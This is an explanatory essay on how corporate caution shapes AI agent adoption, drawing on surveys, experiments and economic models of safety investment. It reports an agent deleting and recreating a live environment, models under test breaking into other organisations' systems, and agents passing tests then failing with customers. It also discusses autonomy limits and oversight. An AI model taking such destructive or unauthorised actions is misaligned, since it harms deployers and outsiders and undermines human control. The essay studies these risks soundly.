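# Does business caution about AI agents slow or shape the spread of frontier AI?

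## What it means for caution to slow or shape the spread of AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to complete a task over several steps. A chatbot returns text, while an agent may also query a database, edit code, send an email or place an order. Companies now use agents in banking, software, customer service and many other areas, but many of these companies say that agents are insecure and hard to control. Their concern may delay the spread of the most capable AI, or it may only change where they use agents and what they allow agents to do. Demand for controllable agents might lead developers to build better-behaved models, or it might mainly expand the market for contracts, certificates and insurance that shift losses to someone else.

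A company that takes orders through its own website might have to decide whether an agent should repair the software behind it. The software is live, or "in production", so a bad change reaches customers at once. The company can refuse to use the agent, let it read the logs and draft a repair for an engineer to apply, let it apply repairs that a person has approved, or let it act alone. VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked 140 of its readers and panel members about a version of this choice in August 2026. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 27% already let some low-risk agents make changes without human review, 20% were building toward that within a year, 35% ruled it out for the foreseeable future, and 16% deployed no autonomous agents. The respondents chose to take part, so the figures are better evidence of the range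 of answers than of how common each answer is in the market.

Amazon moved along this range after problems with Kiro, an agentic coding tool that it sells and also uses on its own systems. In December 2025 an Amazon cloud service for tracking costs went down. According to the Financial Times, as summarised by The Decoder, engineers had let Kiro make changes, the agent deleted and recreated the environment, and a 13-hour interruption followed. Amazon disputes this, blaming user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. Afterwards it made peer review mandatory for access to production. After later outages in its retail business, it turned to sign-off by senior engineers, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Amazon still uses agents, and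 *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes one that investigates alarms for the Kiro team at any hour. It connects to the team's cloud accounts with read-only credentials, 96.9% of its tool calls are reads, and any fix it drafts must pass human review.

### Capability, autonomy and control

Frontier capability is what the most capable current AI models can do. It does not determine how much an agent does by itself. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) defines capability as how well an agent performs on evaluation benchmarks and autonomy as how far it acts without a user's involvement. For example, the company with the website could buy the best model on the market and let it only write drafts.

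There is some evidence that people give AI models less autonomy than the models can handle, a gap that Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) calls a "deployment overhang". One comparison behind this claim is weak because it sets human working time against an agent's running time, and Anthropic itself warns against comparing the two directly. An outside estimate found that the model Claude Opus 4.5 could finish, half the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while only one in a thousand working stretches in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lasted more than about 42 minutes. Better evidence is that these longest stretches nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, and grew smoothly, without the jumps at each new model release that one would expect if capability alone set autonomy.

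An autonomy limit is any rule that restricts what an agent may do without a person, such as read-only access, a cap on steps or required approval. Amazon's alarm agent, for example, can investigate on its own but cannot ship a fix on its own. The deployer usually sets the limit. Kiro asks for authorization before any action by default, and users configure what it may do, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) uses a five-level scale from Feng and colleagues that grades autonomy by the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or, at the highest level, observer. The breadth of an agent's tools is a separate measure in this scheme, called agency, so an agent with few tools and no supervision has low agency and high autonomy. Read-only access, which restricts an agent's tools,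 and approval rules, which restrict its independence, are both autonomy limits in the broad sense.

Controllability is how far the people responsible for an agent can restrict, watch, correct and stop it. It determines whether a company's limits on an agent hold and whether anyone can step in when they fail. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of 30 deployed agents, found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. It also found that users of 5 of the agents cannot easily intervene between sending a request and the end of the run. People can relax their limits while keeping control. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving individual actions about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the rate passes 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

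### Speed and shape

Diffusion is the spread of a technology across firms and, within each firm, across tasks. *Adoption of New Technology* (Hall and Khan, 2003) treats it as the sum of many separate decisions, each a choice between adopting now and deferring the decision. The number of adopters over time usually follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off at a ceiling. Caution can stretch this curve by delaying adoption, and it can also lower the ceiling by preventing adoption altogether. In VentureBeat's survey, the 20% who were building toward unreviewed changes were moving toward adoption, while the 35% who ruled such changes out may never adopt them.

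Caution slows the spread of agents when it makes firms adopt them later, and shapes it when it changes which tasks and powers firms give agents or which suppliers they choose. If the company with the website waits a year, caution has delayed its adoption by a year. If it starts today but lets the agent write only drafts, a count of adopters will show no delay, even though the agent does only part of what it could.

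Counts of adopters miss a great deal of a technology's spread because firms tend to use it for a narrow set of tasks first and for general use later (*Anthropic Economic Index report*, 2025). *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measures the later stage with records from ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's workplace product. Total output grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among firms that had adopted by the start of that period, so those firms account for about half of the increase. Nearly all of this output came from chat, so the share could differ for agents.

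Interviews with teams that run agents suggest that teams can adopt the newest models quickly and still keep them under tight limits. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 deployments closely and surveyed people behind 86 more between April and November 2025. Of the 20 teams, 17 used closed models from commercial providers, and 10 named models that were state of the art at the time. Yet 68% of the 60 survey respondents who answered the question said that their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. The shape of adoption also includes the choice of supplier, and the three teams with open models had reasons such as running costs or rules against sharing sensitive data.

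Caution that shapes how a company uses agents can also slow their spread. If a company adopts an agent immediately but limits it to writing drafts for three years, it delays using agents to change live software by three years. Limits can also speed adoption, since a nervous company may start using agents only because it can restrict them to read-only access. It therefore matters whether companies loosen their limits over time, which can't be determined from data collected at a single point.

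### Three things called risk aversion

People call a firm that holds back "risk-averse", but the label covers three different conditions. Suppose an AI agent would save a company $300,000 a year and a serious outage would cost it $10 million (both figures are invented).

If the agent has a 4% chance of causing such an outage in a year, the expected loss (the chance times the cost) is $400,000, and the company should refuse. The break-even chance is 3%, so a company with a sound estimate above that figure is right to refuse, even if it looks timid. Better evidence about failure rates would change its decision. A company may also gain by waiting for such evidence before it sinks money into adoption, as Hall and Khan explain. Neither refusing nor waiting requires a distaste for risk.

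At a 2% chance, the expected loss falls to $200,000, and the company gains $100,000 on average. If it still refuses because it would rather give up that gain than risk losing $10 million, it is risk-averse in the economist's sense. Insurance could change this company's decision. At a premium between $200,000 and $300,000, the insurer expects to cover its claims, and the company keeps part of the saving without risking the $10 million loss.

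The manager who has to approve an agent would take much of the blame for an outage, while the saving goes to the company. The manager may therefore refuse even when the chance of an outage is 1% and the company would expect to gain $200,000. A certificate, a famous supplier or proof that competitors also use agents might be enough to reassure the manager, even without changing the odds of an outage. Few managers would give fear of blame as their reason in a survey, so the evidence for it will mostly be indirect.

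Fear of blame can also speed up adoption. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that companies push engineers to produce more code with AI tools, often without proper oversight. At such a company, holding back may be the greater risk to an engineer's career. Citing press reports, Nolan also writes that an internal Amazon document on the later outages first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, but that the reference disappeared before the meeting. Attributing an outage to "user error" holds a person responsible, and engineers who see this may become more reluctant to approve an agent's work.

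### Less harm, or someone else's loss

The provider is the company that supplies the model, and the deployer is the company that puts it to work. When a deployer spends money out of caution, the purchase may make harm less likely or change who pays for it. One way to tell which is to imagine that nobody could claim compensation or assign fault afterwards. Read-only credentials would still stop an agent from deleting a database, but an indemnity, which is a contractual promise to cover another party's losses from stated causes, would be worthless. A liability-shifting product is a contract term, certificate or policy that changes who pays for or answers for harm without itself making harm less likely.

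Shifting liability can still change behaviour indirectly. A provider that has promised to pay for losses may take more care, while a deployer whose losses are covered may take less, which economists call moral hazard. An exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss from an insurance policy, leaves the policyholder to bear that loss and so gives it a reason to be careful. Some losses are externalities, meaning they fall on people outside the transaction that caused them. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), for instance, recounts how models under test at several developers got into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026. Buyers and sellers have little reason to spend money preventing such losses unless the law or their reputation gives them one.

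Pan and colleagues interviewed a team whose agent handles medical records. The team's agreement with its model provider forbids the provider to train on its users' data. This keeps the records out of future models if the provider complies, and gives the team a claim for breach of contract if it does not.

LegalZoom, an online legal-services company, requires a person to approve each proposed change to production data. In the stricter version, the approver cannot be the proposer, and the system rereads the record before writing to it and rejects the change if the data have changed since the proposal. The company accepts a delay on every change in exchange for a lower risk of error and a record of who approved what. But an Amazon engineer told Nolan that people come to rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". Where that happens, an approval step prevents few errors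 and mainly identifies who to hold responsible for a failure.

A purchase can pass the test without changing any model. Read-only credentials, for example, restrict a badly behaved model as well as a good one. An alignment-relevant property is a trait of the model itself that makes it do what its principals (the people it acts for) intend, such as staying within granted authority or reporting its work truthfully. Finding out whether corporate caution improves AI systems themselves requires looking for changes in these traits, not just sales of safeguards.

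### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Economic models | What firms and developers would do under stated assumptions | Whether real firms fit the assumptions |
| Stated reasons, from surveys and interviews | Motives and obstacles, including those of firms that use no agents | Whether the stated reason drove the decision |
| Observed limits | What deployed agents may do in practice | Why the firm set the limit, and which firms refused the agent |
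| Adoption series | Timing, and changes around a dated event | What would have happened without the event |
| Contracts | Who has promised to pay for what | Whether anyone takes more care as a result |
| Prices | How much buyers will give up for control or cover | Whether they are buying safety or protection from blame |

Usage records also have gaps, though they seem the most reliable of these sources. Chatterji and colleagues note that a firm without a ChatGPT Enterprise account may well use a rival product. Anthropic warns that when an agent seems to work alone in its records, a person may still review the work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

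The main difficulty is telling firms held back by poor reliability from firms held back by fear of losing control. Both can respond by giving an agent read-only access, whether they expect it to make mistakes or to exceed its authority. Pan and colleagues found that 38% of practitioners ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority, against 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. The teams they interviewed put correctness ahead of security and thought limits such as read-only access largely took care of security. The same limit therefore serves both purposes, and even the people who set it might struggle to say how much each one mattered. Survey questions can make the two harder to separate. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) covers a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 developers and technology professionals and gives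 a single headline figure, 82%, for worry about agents' accuracy and security.

How caution affects the spread of agents over time depends on why firms limit them. If the obstacle is unreliability, limits should loosen as models make fewer mistakes, and buyers will reward accuracy. If firms fear losing control, more capable models may make them more careful, and buyers will have a reason to reward models that stay within their authority. The most useful cases for distinguishing these motives are those where limits don't follow error rates, for example when error rates fall but limits stay in place, or when an incident exposes disobedience and firms tighten limits even though error rates haven't changed.

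Among organisations with autonomous agents in VentureBeat's surveys, the share that allowed unreviewed production changes or was building toward them fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August, as developers were disclosing the break-ins. But 61% of the August respondents whose organisations test before release had also seen an agent or AI feature pass its tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year. Either experience could explain the drop, but Plumb notes that the data do not establish whether one of them or something else caused it.

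## Why a firm may wait, or give an agent only limited powers

A company that would gain on average by using an agent today may gain even more by starting next year. Economists call the extra gain the option value of waiting, and Dixit and Pindyck's textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* builds a theory of corporate investment on it. Waiting has this value when a company cannot undo its decision and will know more later, even if the company does not dislike risk.

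Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, describes a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 this year. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now brings in sales worth $1,100 on average, a profit of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, because the company avoids building a factory whose widgets sell for only $50. But waiting means losing the first year of sales, so if the factory cost less than $642, the company should build at once. McDonald and Siegel found in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* that, with plausible figures, it may be best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost.

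### An agent over three years

A company can stop using an AI agent more easily than it can sell a factory, but it can't undo damage the agent has already caused, such as a leak of customer records.

Suppose an agent would earn a company $1 million a year for three years, but there is a 20% chance that it has a hidden fault. The fault would cause a $6 million loss in the first year, and the company would then withdraw the agent. (These figures are invented and ignore interest.) If the company deploys the agent now, a sound one earns $3 million, while a faulty one earns $1 million and loses $6 million. The average is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (1 − 6), or $1.4 million, so a company that had to choose between deploying now and never should deploy.

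But if other companies deploy the same agent this year, this company can watch them and start in the second year only if the agent proves good. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × $2 million, or $1.6 million. The company gives up a year of earnings but avoids the loss.

The company could also start now with limits on what the agent may do. Suppose the limits halve the first year's earnings and cut the possible loss to a tenth. A good agent then brings in $2.5 million over the three years, and a bad one earns $0.5 million and loses $0.6 million before the company withdraws it. The average is $1.98 million, the highest of the three options.

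| Plan for the first year | Average value with a $6 million loss | Average value with a $4 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full powers | $1.4 million | $1.8 million |
| No use, learn from others | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
| Limited powers | $1.98 million | $2.02 million |

If the loss is $4 million, deploying at full power is better than waiting, but starting with limited powers is better than either. Limits are the best choice for any loss between about $2.8 million and $25 million. In that range, a careful company starts on the same day as a reckless one but gives its agent fewer powers. Caution changes the form of adoption more than its date, although the agent gets its full powers a year later.

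Insurance alone would not give a company that is waiting for information a reason to deploy immediately. A policy against the $6 million loss would cost at least $1.2 million, the expected payout, and at that price immediate deployment is still worth $1.4 million. Pindyck reaches the same result for the widget factory when its owner can hedge against a fall in price.

### What the example assumes

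The limits in the example reduce the loss far more than the earnings. Read-only access may have nearly this effect when most of an agent's value comes from finding a problem, as with the alarm agent at Amazon. It works much less well when the value comes from acting, such as placing orders. If limits cut both the loss and the earnings to a tenth, a limited first year gives a total of $1.58 million, slightly less than waiting.

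The example also assumes that the company knows by the end of the first year whether its agent is good. Suppose instead that no other company uses the agent and the limits keep any fault from showing. After a year the company has earned $0.5 million but still doesn't know whether the agent is good. Giving the agent full powers for the remaining two years is now worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (1 − 6), or $0.6 million, whereas keeping the limits is worth $1 million. So the company keeps them, even though there is an 80% chance that the agent is good. The temporary limits become permanent because they prevent the failure that would have revealed a fault. Approval rules have an advantage here over read-only access, since a person who reviews proposed changes can see what the agent would have done.

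News from other companies helps a waiting company only if it applies to the agent that company will eventually use. Providers replace their models often, so a year of trouble-free use of one model may reveal little about the next. A company also sometimes has to invest quickly to forestall its rivals, as Pindyck notes. If a year's delay cost the company in the example another $300,000 in lost customers, waiting would be worth $1.3 million, less than deploying immediately.

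Waiting to learn from others also works only if some company deploys first. If every company waits, they start the second year having learned nothing. Deploying at full power is then worth $0.6 million, while waiting another year for others to try the agent appears to be worth $0.8 million, so they all wait again. In the third year, deployment is worth minus $0.2 million on average, and nobody adopts. Each company has earned nothing, although waiting had looked $200,000 better than deploying at once.

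A company that foresaw this would do better to go first, but it would prefer another company to do so, because the first company bears the cost of finding the fault and the others can then learn about it for free. Limited use can remove this reason to wait. If a year of limited use is enough to expose the fault, a company earns $1.98 million on average by starting now, whatever the others do. But the others benefit only if they hear about the failures, and a company whose agent has just leaked its customers' records may not want to publicise it.

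### How fast society should adopt

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly a whole economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but might turn out to have seriously harmful uses. In their model, a planner who is indifferent to risk decides when each sector should switch to the technology. If the harm appears, some sectors that have switched can't switch back. Each year without harm makes the planner more confident that none will appear.

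A sector should switch once its yearly gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That expected loss is the chance that a disaster strikes, times the chance that the sector cannot switch back, times the sum of the lost output and the damage that would follow. As confidence grows and the technology improves, more sectors meet this condition. Adoption starts slowly and later speeds up.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% chance that the technology is harmful, a 50% chance that a sector is stuck with it, and damages of one to five times the sector's output. Any harm takes 20 years on average to appear. Full adoption then takes about 40 years when the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years when it adds 1.8 points. The more powerful technology should spread more slowly because the damage grows with its capability. Faster growth also makes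 the distant future count for more, so a few years' delay matters less. These figures are a poor guide to the timing of AI agent adoption, partly because their example technology starts out no better than the one it replaces, so the planner loses nothing by waiting at first.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt a new technology sooner than is best for society because they count only the harm that falls on themselves. They may also adopt it for the wrong uses first. For example, disinformation made with AI could be disastrous for democracy but still profitable for a social media platform. Even businesses that describe themselves as very cautious could therefore be moving too fast where society has most to lose.

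The case for adopting a technology slowly depends on how people find out about its harms. Acemoglu and Lensman's model assumes, for simplicity, that people learn about harms at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where people discover harm only through use. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering that a technology is harmful rises in proportion to its adoption, so it is zero if nobody adopts it.

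Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if it is harmful, also a damage of 4. A planner who could not learn whether it is harmful would adopt it only if the chance of harm were below 25%. If one period of full use shows whether the AI is harmful, the planner can stop after that period. With a chance of harm *p*, adopting then has an expected value of 1 − 4*p* in the first period and 1 − *p* in the second, so the total is positive if *p* is below 40%. Between 25% and 40%, the planner accepts an expected loss in the first period to learn whether to keep using the AI in the second.

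If adoption is irreversible, Gans's conclusion depends on how optimistic the planner is at the start. A planner who would have adopted anyway may slow down, as Acemoglu and Lensman recommend, and a moderately pessimistic one may start on a small scale just to learn. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) favours small-scale experiments over a pause.

When adoption is reversible, though, starting small has no advantage in Gans's model. Using half as much AI halves both the damage and the chance of discovering it, so the planner should adopt fully or not at all. The limited first year does better in the three-year example because it cuts the loss by nine-tenths and still exposes every bad agent. For a real company, the value of starting small depends largely on whether its limits reduce the harm more than they reduce what it learns.

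Both kinds of learning seem to apply to agents. Many respondents to VentureBeat's August survey had seen an agent or AI feature pass its tests and then fail in front of customers, which supports Gans's argument. But the break-ins of summer 2026 happened while developers were testing their models, so other companies could learn from these incidents without deploying anything.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both in one model, where a regulator oversees a company that knows at least as much as the regulator does. The regulator's best policy is to cap how fast the company may scale up the technology and revise the cap as evidence comes in. Society does not lose if the company goes more slowly than the cap, because the company cares less than society about the harm, or gains more from success, and so holds back only when the information it expects is worth the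 delay. This result is reassuring about business caution, but the model leaves out less admirable motives for it, such as managers' fear of blame and the wish to wait and learn from competitors' mistakes.

### Experiments on giving up control

People may also want limits for reasons that have little to do with the size of a loss. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that most people would rely on a forecasting algorithm they knew nothing about, but many abandoned it after seeing it make mistakes, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. They called this algorithm aversion. Their 2016 paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether giving people a little control would reduce it.

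In the first of the three studies, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test, using nine facts about each. Accurate forecasts earned a bonus of up to $5. Participants could use a statistical model, which the researchers told them was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among those who had to accept its forecasts unchanged or do without them, 32% chose the model. The share was 76% among those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% among those who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. Both groups made smaller errors and earned more than the first group because more of them used the model.

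The second study, with 816 people online, varied how much participants could adjust the model's output. When they couldn't adjust it at all, 47% chose to use the model. When they could adjust it by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% did. Participants wanted some control, but reducing the limit from 10 percentiles to 2 made no detectable difference to their choice.

In the third study, 818 people made two rounds of forecasts and saw their results in between. Of those who could adjust the model in the first round, 30% let the model make all their forecasts in the second, compared with 12% of those who could not. Early control may have made people more willing to give it up later. However, the people without control had made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they had not learned how inaccurate their own judgment was.

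None of this requires a special dislike of machines. In a supplementary experiment, letting people make small adjustments raised their use of another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, about as much as it raised their use of the algorithm's, from 46% to 69%. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed with either ChatGPT-5.5 or a person how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. They preferred the AI's advice, although neither kind of adviser changed how much they gave.

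*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared AI that advises users with AI that acts for them. In the study, 243 people in groups of three traded coloured chips for a cash bonus. Each group played three games, with a different kind of AI help in each. An "Advisor" suggested moves, a "Coach" commented on moves the player had planned, and a "Delegate" made moves that the player could not veto. Players could always decline the help. When asked which they would want in future, 44% chose the Advisor and 19% the Delegate.

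Yet only games with the Delegate showed a sizeable gain over groups without AI, whose results came from an earlier experiment. On a scale where 1 is the best possible total, the groups without AI reached 0.537, and access to the Delegate added 0.084. This result is suggestive at best, since its p-value rises from 0.033 to 0.10 after correction for multiple comparisons. Zhu and colleagues think that players with the Advisor lost the benefit by rewriting or ignoring good offers. Players also had only 60 seconds per turn, and the AI used about ten of them, which left less time to consider its suggestions. More importantly, nothing in the game resembled a $6 million loss, so the experiment measured what people give up by keeping control when there is little harm to prevent.

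A similar preference appears in experiments where group members must together contribute enough money to avert a shared loss. According to the review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), groups that delegated to agents were more successful, but most participants said afterwards that they would rather play themselves. The review suggests that unequal gains within the groups may explain this preference. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 possible uses of agents, and many wanted the agent to do most of the work while a person kept oversight or the final say.

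People may not act on such a preference when they have a real task to finish. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, gave 50 students an assistant that could create, read, update and delete records in a web application. Students sent it about as many messages per deletion (0.386) as per reading task (0.391), and fewer per update (0.250). The differences were not statistically significant, and about half the variation in use came from differences between students. Dizon and colleagues call the result on risk inconclusive, because a count of messages cannot show whether people phrase dangerous requests more carefully. The records belonged to a system built for the experiment, so a wrong deletion probably had no consequences for the students.

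People could also trust an agent too much. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) tested whether people overestimate how closely a chatbot's choices match their own. Participants made choices about risk, delayed payments and sharing money, then predicted what the chatbot would choose on a user's behalf. Someone who overestimates the match will set too few limits on an agent.

### From individuals to companies

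Companies sometimes neglect useful algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a survey of 240 firms in which many did not use algorithms for forecasting, and those that did made fewer errors. But a firm may lack the data or staff to use one, so the survey does not establish that aversion kept firms from using algorithms. The participants in the researchers' own experiments were mostly students and online workers with a few dollars at stake, and the researchers note that studying professional forecasters would be especially informative.

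The people in these experiments also personally gained or lost from their own choices. A manager who fears blame for an agent's failure has a stronger reason to want control than any participant had. But a company can hire specialists, run trials and compare results over months, which should weaken a mere dislike of visible mistakes.

Both the option value of waiting and the forecasting experiments suggest that companies will adopt agents more readily when they can limit them. They differ on how much the strength of the limit should matter. In the three-year example, a limit that barely reduces the loss is worth little, and a careful company would refuse to start with only that protection. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants settled for almost any amount of control. If companies behave like them, a token approval step could be enough to get an agent adopted, and adoption under limits would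 be weak evidence that the limits make anyone safer.

A few executives may set the rules for thousands of employees, so their personal attitudes could matter more than the average attitude in an experiment. But their instructions may have little effect on how much employees use an agent. Dizon and colleagues told half of the students who had an assistant to rely on it as much as possible. This raised its use only modestly, and some students hardly used it. Employees may respond similarly when their company adopts an agent, which would slow its spread from task to task even after management has stopped worrying.

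## Economic models of who pays for safer AI

Besides delaying an agent's use or limiting its powers, a company can make the agent itself safer by adapting and testing it for its own use. The provider can also make it safer by training the model better. This work costs money, and part of the benefit often goes to someone else. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, private companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many harms from AI fall on third parties. Economists use formal models to work out when a deployer's wish to avoid losses gives the provider a reason to build a safer product.

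### One provider and several deployers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing companies. The language model lowers the companies' production costs but also causes accidents. For example, a travel agency's chatbot might give unqualified legal advice to a customer who wants to cancel a booking. The companies bear the cost of accidents through fines or a damaged reputation, and the provider bears none of it directly.

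The parties move in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in the safety of its model.
2. Each deployer bargains with the provider over a fee for access.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety work to add for its own use.
4. The deployers decide how much to produce, and compete for customers.

Everyone knows what happened in the earlier steps and can predict the later ones. The provider therefore has a reason to invest in step 1 even though accidents cost it nothing, because it can charge more for a safer model in step 2.

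A deployer's cost for each unit it produces is

c = a + b / (n_eff)^β

where *a* is the cost that would remain with perfect safety training, *b* is the extra cost of accidents when the model has only its baseline training, n_eff is the effective amount of safety training data, and *β* determines how quickly more data reduces the extra cost. Suppose *a* is 0.3, *b* is 0.1 and *β* is 0.5. One unit of data then gives a cost of 0.40, four units give 0.35, and sixteen give 0.325. Halving the cost of accidents takes four times as much data.

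A deployer's own data count in full because they fit its task. The provider's data help every deployer but fit each task less well, so *n* units from the provider count only as n^ρ, where *ρ* is between 0 and 1. If *ρ* is 0.5, the provider needs 15 units beyond the baseline to lower the cost to 0.35, while a deployer working alone needs 3. At the same price per unit, having the provider do the work is cheaper once it has more than five customers.

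The formula describes errors, such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, that become steadily rarer with more training. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The break-ins of summer 2026 also fit the model badly, because they harmed other organisations and because it is unclear whether more safety data would make such behaviour steadily rarer.

### An example with two competitors

Suppose two deployers sell products with a substitutability of 0.5, on a scale from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. In Tsoy's equilibrium, each firm's profit per unit of market size, before access fees and the cost of safety work, is the square of

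(1.5 − 2 × own cost + 0.5 × rival's cost) / 3.75

| Cost of firm A | Cost of firm B | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.0576 | 0.0576 |
| 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.0711 | 0.0544 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.0676 | 0.0676 |

If firm A lowers its cost to 0.35 through its own safety work, it gains 0.0135. Firm B loses 0.0032 because some of its customers move to A, so the two firms together gain only about 0.010. If the work costs 0.012, each firm should do it whatever the other does, since it raises the firm's profit by at least 0.0132 before that cost. But once both have done it, each earns 0.0556, less than the 0.0576 it earned before. This is why Tsoy finds that competition leads deployers to invest more in safety than is best for the industry's profit.

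This competition lowers the price from 0.64 to 0.61, which gains customers 0.015 in total, while the two firms together lose 0.004. Under Tsoy's formulas, deployers invest more than is best for firms and customers combined only in markets with many competitors, at least eight when substitutability is 0.5.

The provider's safety work lowers both firms' costs. If it lowers each firm's cost to 0.35, the two firms gain 0.0200 in total. The provider's share of this gain depends on the fees it can negotiate. Suppose each firm pays a fixed subscription, has as much bargaining power as the provider, and would have a cost of 0.45 without the model. Access to the model is then worth 0.0121 to each firm before the safety work and 0.0249 after it. The provider gets half of each firm's increase, or 0.0128 in total, so it will not do safety work that costs 0.016, even though the work is worth 0.0200 to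 its customers.

The two firms would gain by jointly paying the provider to do the work, but each bargains separately, after the provider has already spent the money. Tsoy concludes that the provider may invest too little, since a provider with enough bargaining power can instead invest too much. A firm without the model would lose customers to a rival that has it, so access is worth more to each firm than it adds to industry profits. In the example, a provider that received more than about 78% of the value of access would invest too much from the industry's point of view.

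When a provider invests too little in safety, the final product may be no less safe, because deployers that do some safety work themselves each add enough to reach the level they want. Every deployer then pays for work that the provider could have done once. But a provider with enough customers may do so much that deployers add nothing, and the safety of their products then depends only on the provider's choice.

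Competition between providers does not solve the problem in this model. Tsoy argues that a rival provider improves the terms a deployer could get elsewhere, which lowers the fee but doesn't change how much the deployer values extra safety. The provider therefore invests the same amount, as long as switching costs are high enough for providers to make a profit. If deployers use a freely available model instead, safety is generally lower because nobody pays for the shared work.

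The economic model therefore suggests that cautious customers give developers some incentive to build safer AI models. Customers do pay more for safety, but the provider usually receives only part of what its safety work is worth. This matters for alignment-relevant properties such as staying within granted authority, because a provider that trains them into a model does so for all its customers at once. The result is purely theoretical and depends on deployers being similar and on the AI model giving none of them a large advantage.

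### Moving the loss and reducing it

If the provider has too little reason to invest in safety, an obvious remedy is to make it pay for accidents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law to AI agents. When several parties can each reduce a harm, one that bears none of the loss will tend to invest too little in preventing it.

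Tsoy reaches a different conclusion in an extension of his model. If a regulator moves part of the existing liability from deployers to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match, and neither safety nor anyone's profit changes. An indemnity from the provider would presumably work the same way, with the provider charging more to cover it. Liability added to what deployers already bear increases investment in safety if training can prevent most accidents. If it can't, the added liability mainly reduces profits, which leaves less reason to invest.

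The two views differ because they make different assumptions about what the parties can agree on. In his extension, Tsoy assumes that the provider and each deployer bargain over the deployer's safety work as well as the fee. A deployer with an indemnity therefore can't neglect its safety work without breaking the deal, which rules out moral hazard. In practice, a provider may be unable to check how carefully a deployer supervises an agent, and then it matters who bears the loss. Parties can also spend money on avoiding blame. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that insurers and policyholders who want to limit their liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers.

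No agreement between provider and deployer takes account of harm to outsiders, because outsiders are not part of the negotiation. Tsoy's formulas give an estimate of how much this externality matters. When deployers do some of the safety work, they aim for an effective amount of data equal to

(β × b × A / λ)^(1/(1+β))

where *A* measures how strongly profit responds to cost and *λ* is the price of a unit of data. Only the accident costs that deployers bear count towards *b*. If half of the true cost falls on outsiders and *β* is 0.5, deployers aim for 63% of the data they would want if they bore the whole cost, and accidents are 26% more frequent. If nine-tenths falls on outsiders, they aim for 22%, and accidents are more than twice as frequent.

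Fines would raise *b* and so increase investment in safety, but Tsoy notes that they also reduce the profit from using AI and might slow its adoption.

### How a safety rule can reduce safety

A regulator could also set a minimum level of safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that a weak minimum that applies only to deployers can make products less safe. In their model, a provider and a deployer first agree on how to divide the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. The provider then develops the technology to some level of safety, and the deployer can make it safer.

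In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and each party's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the parties share revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25, the product's safety reaches 0.50, and each party earns 0.1875 after costs.

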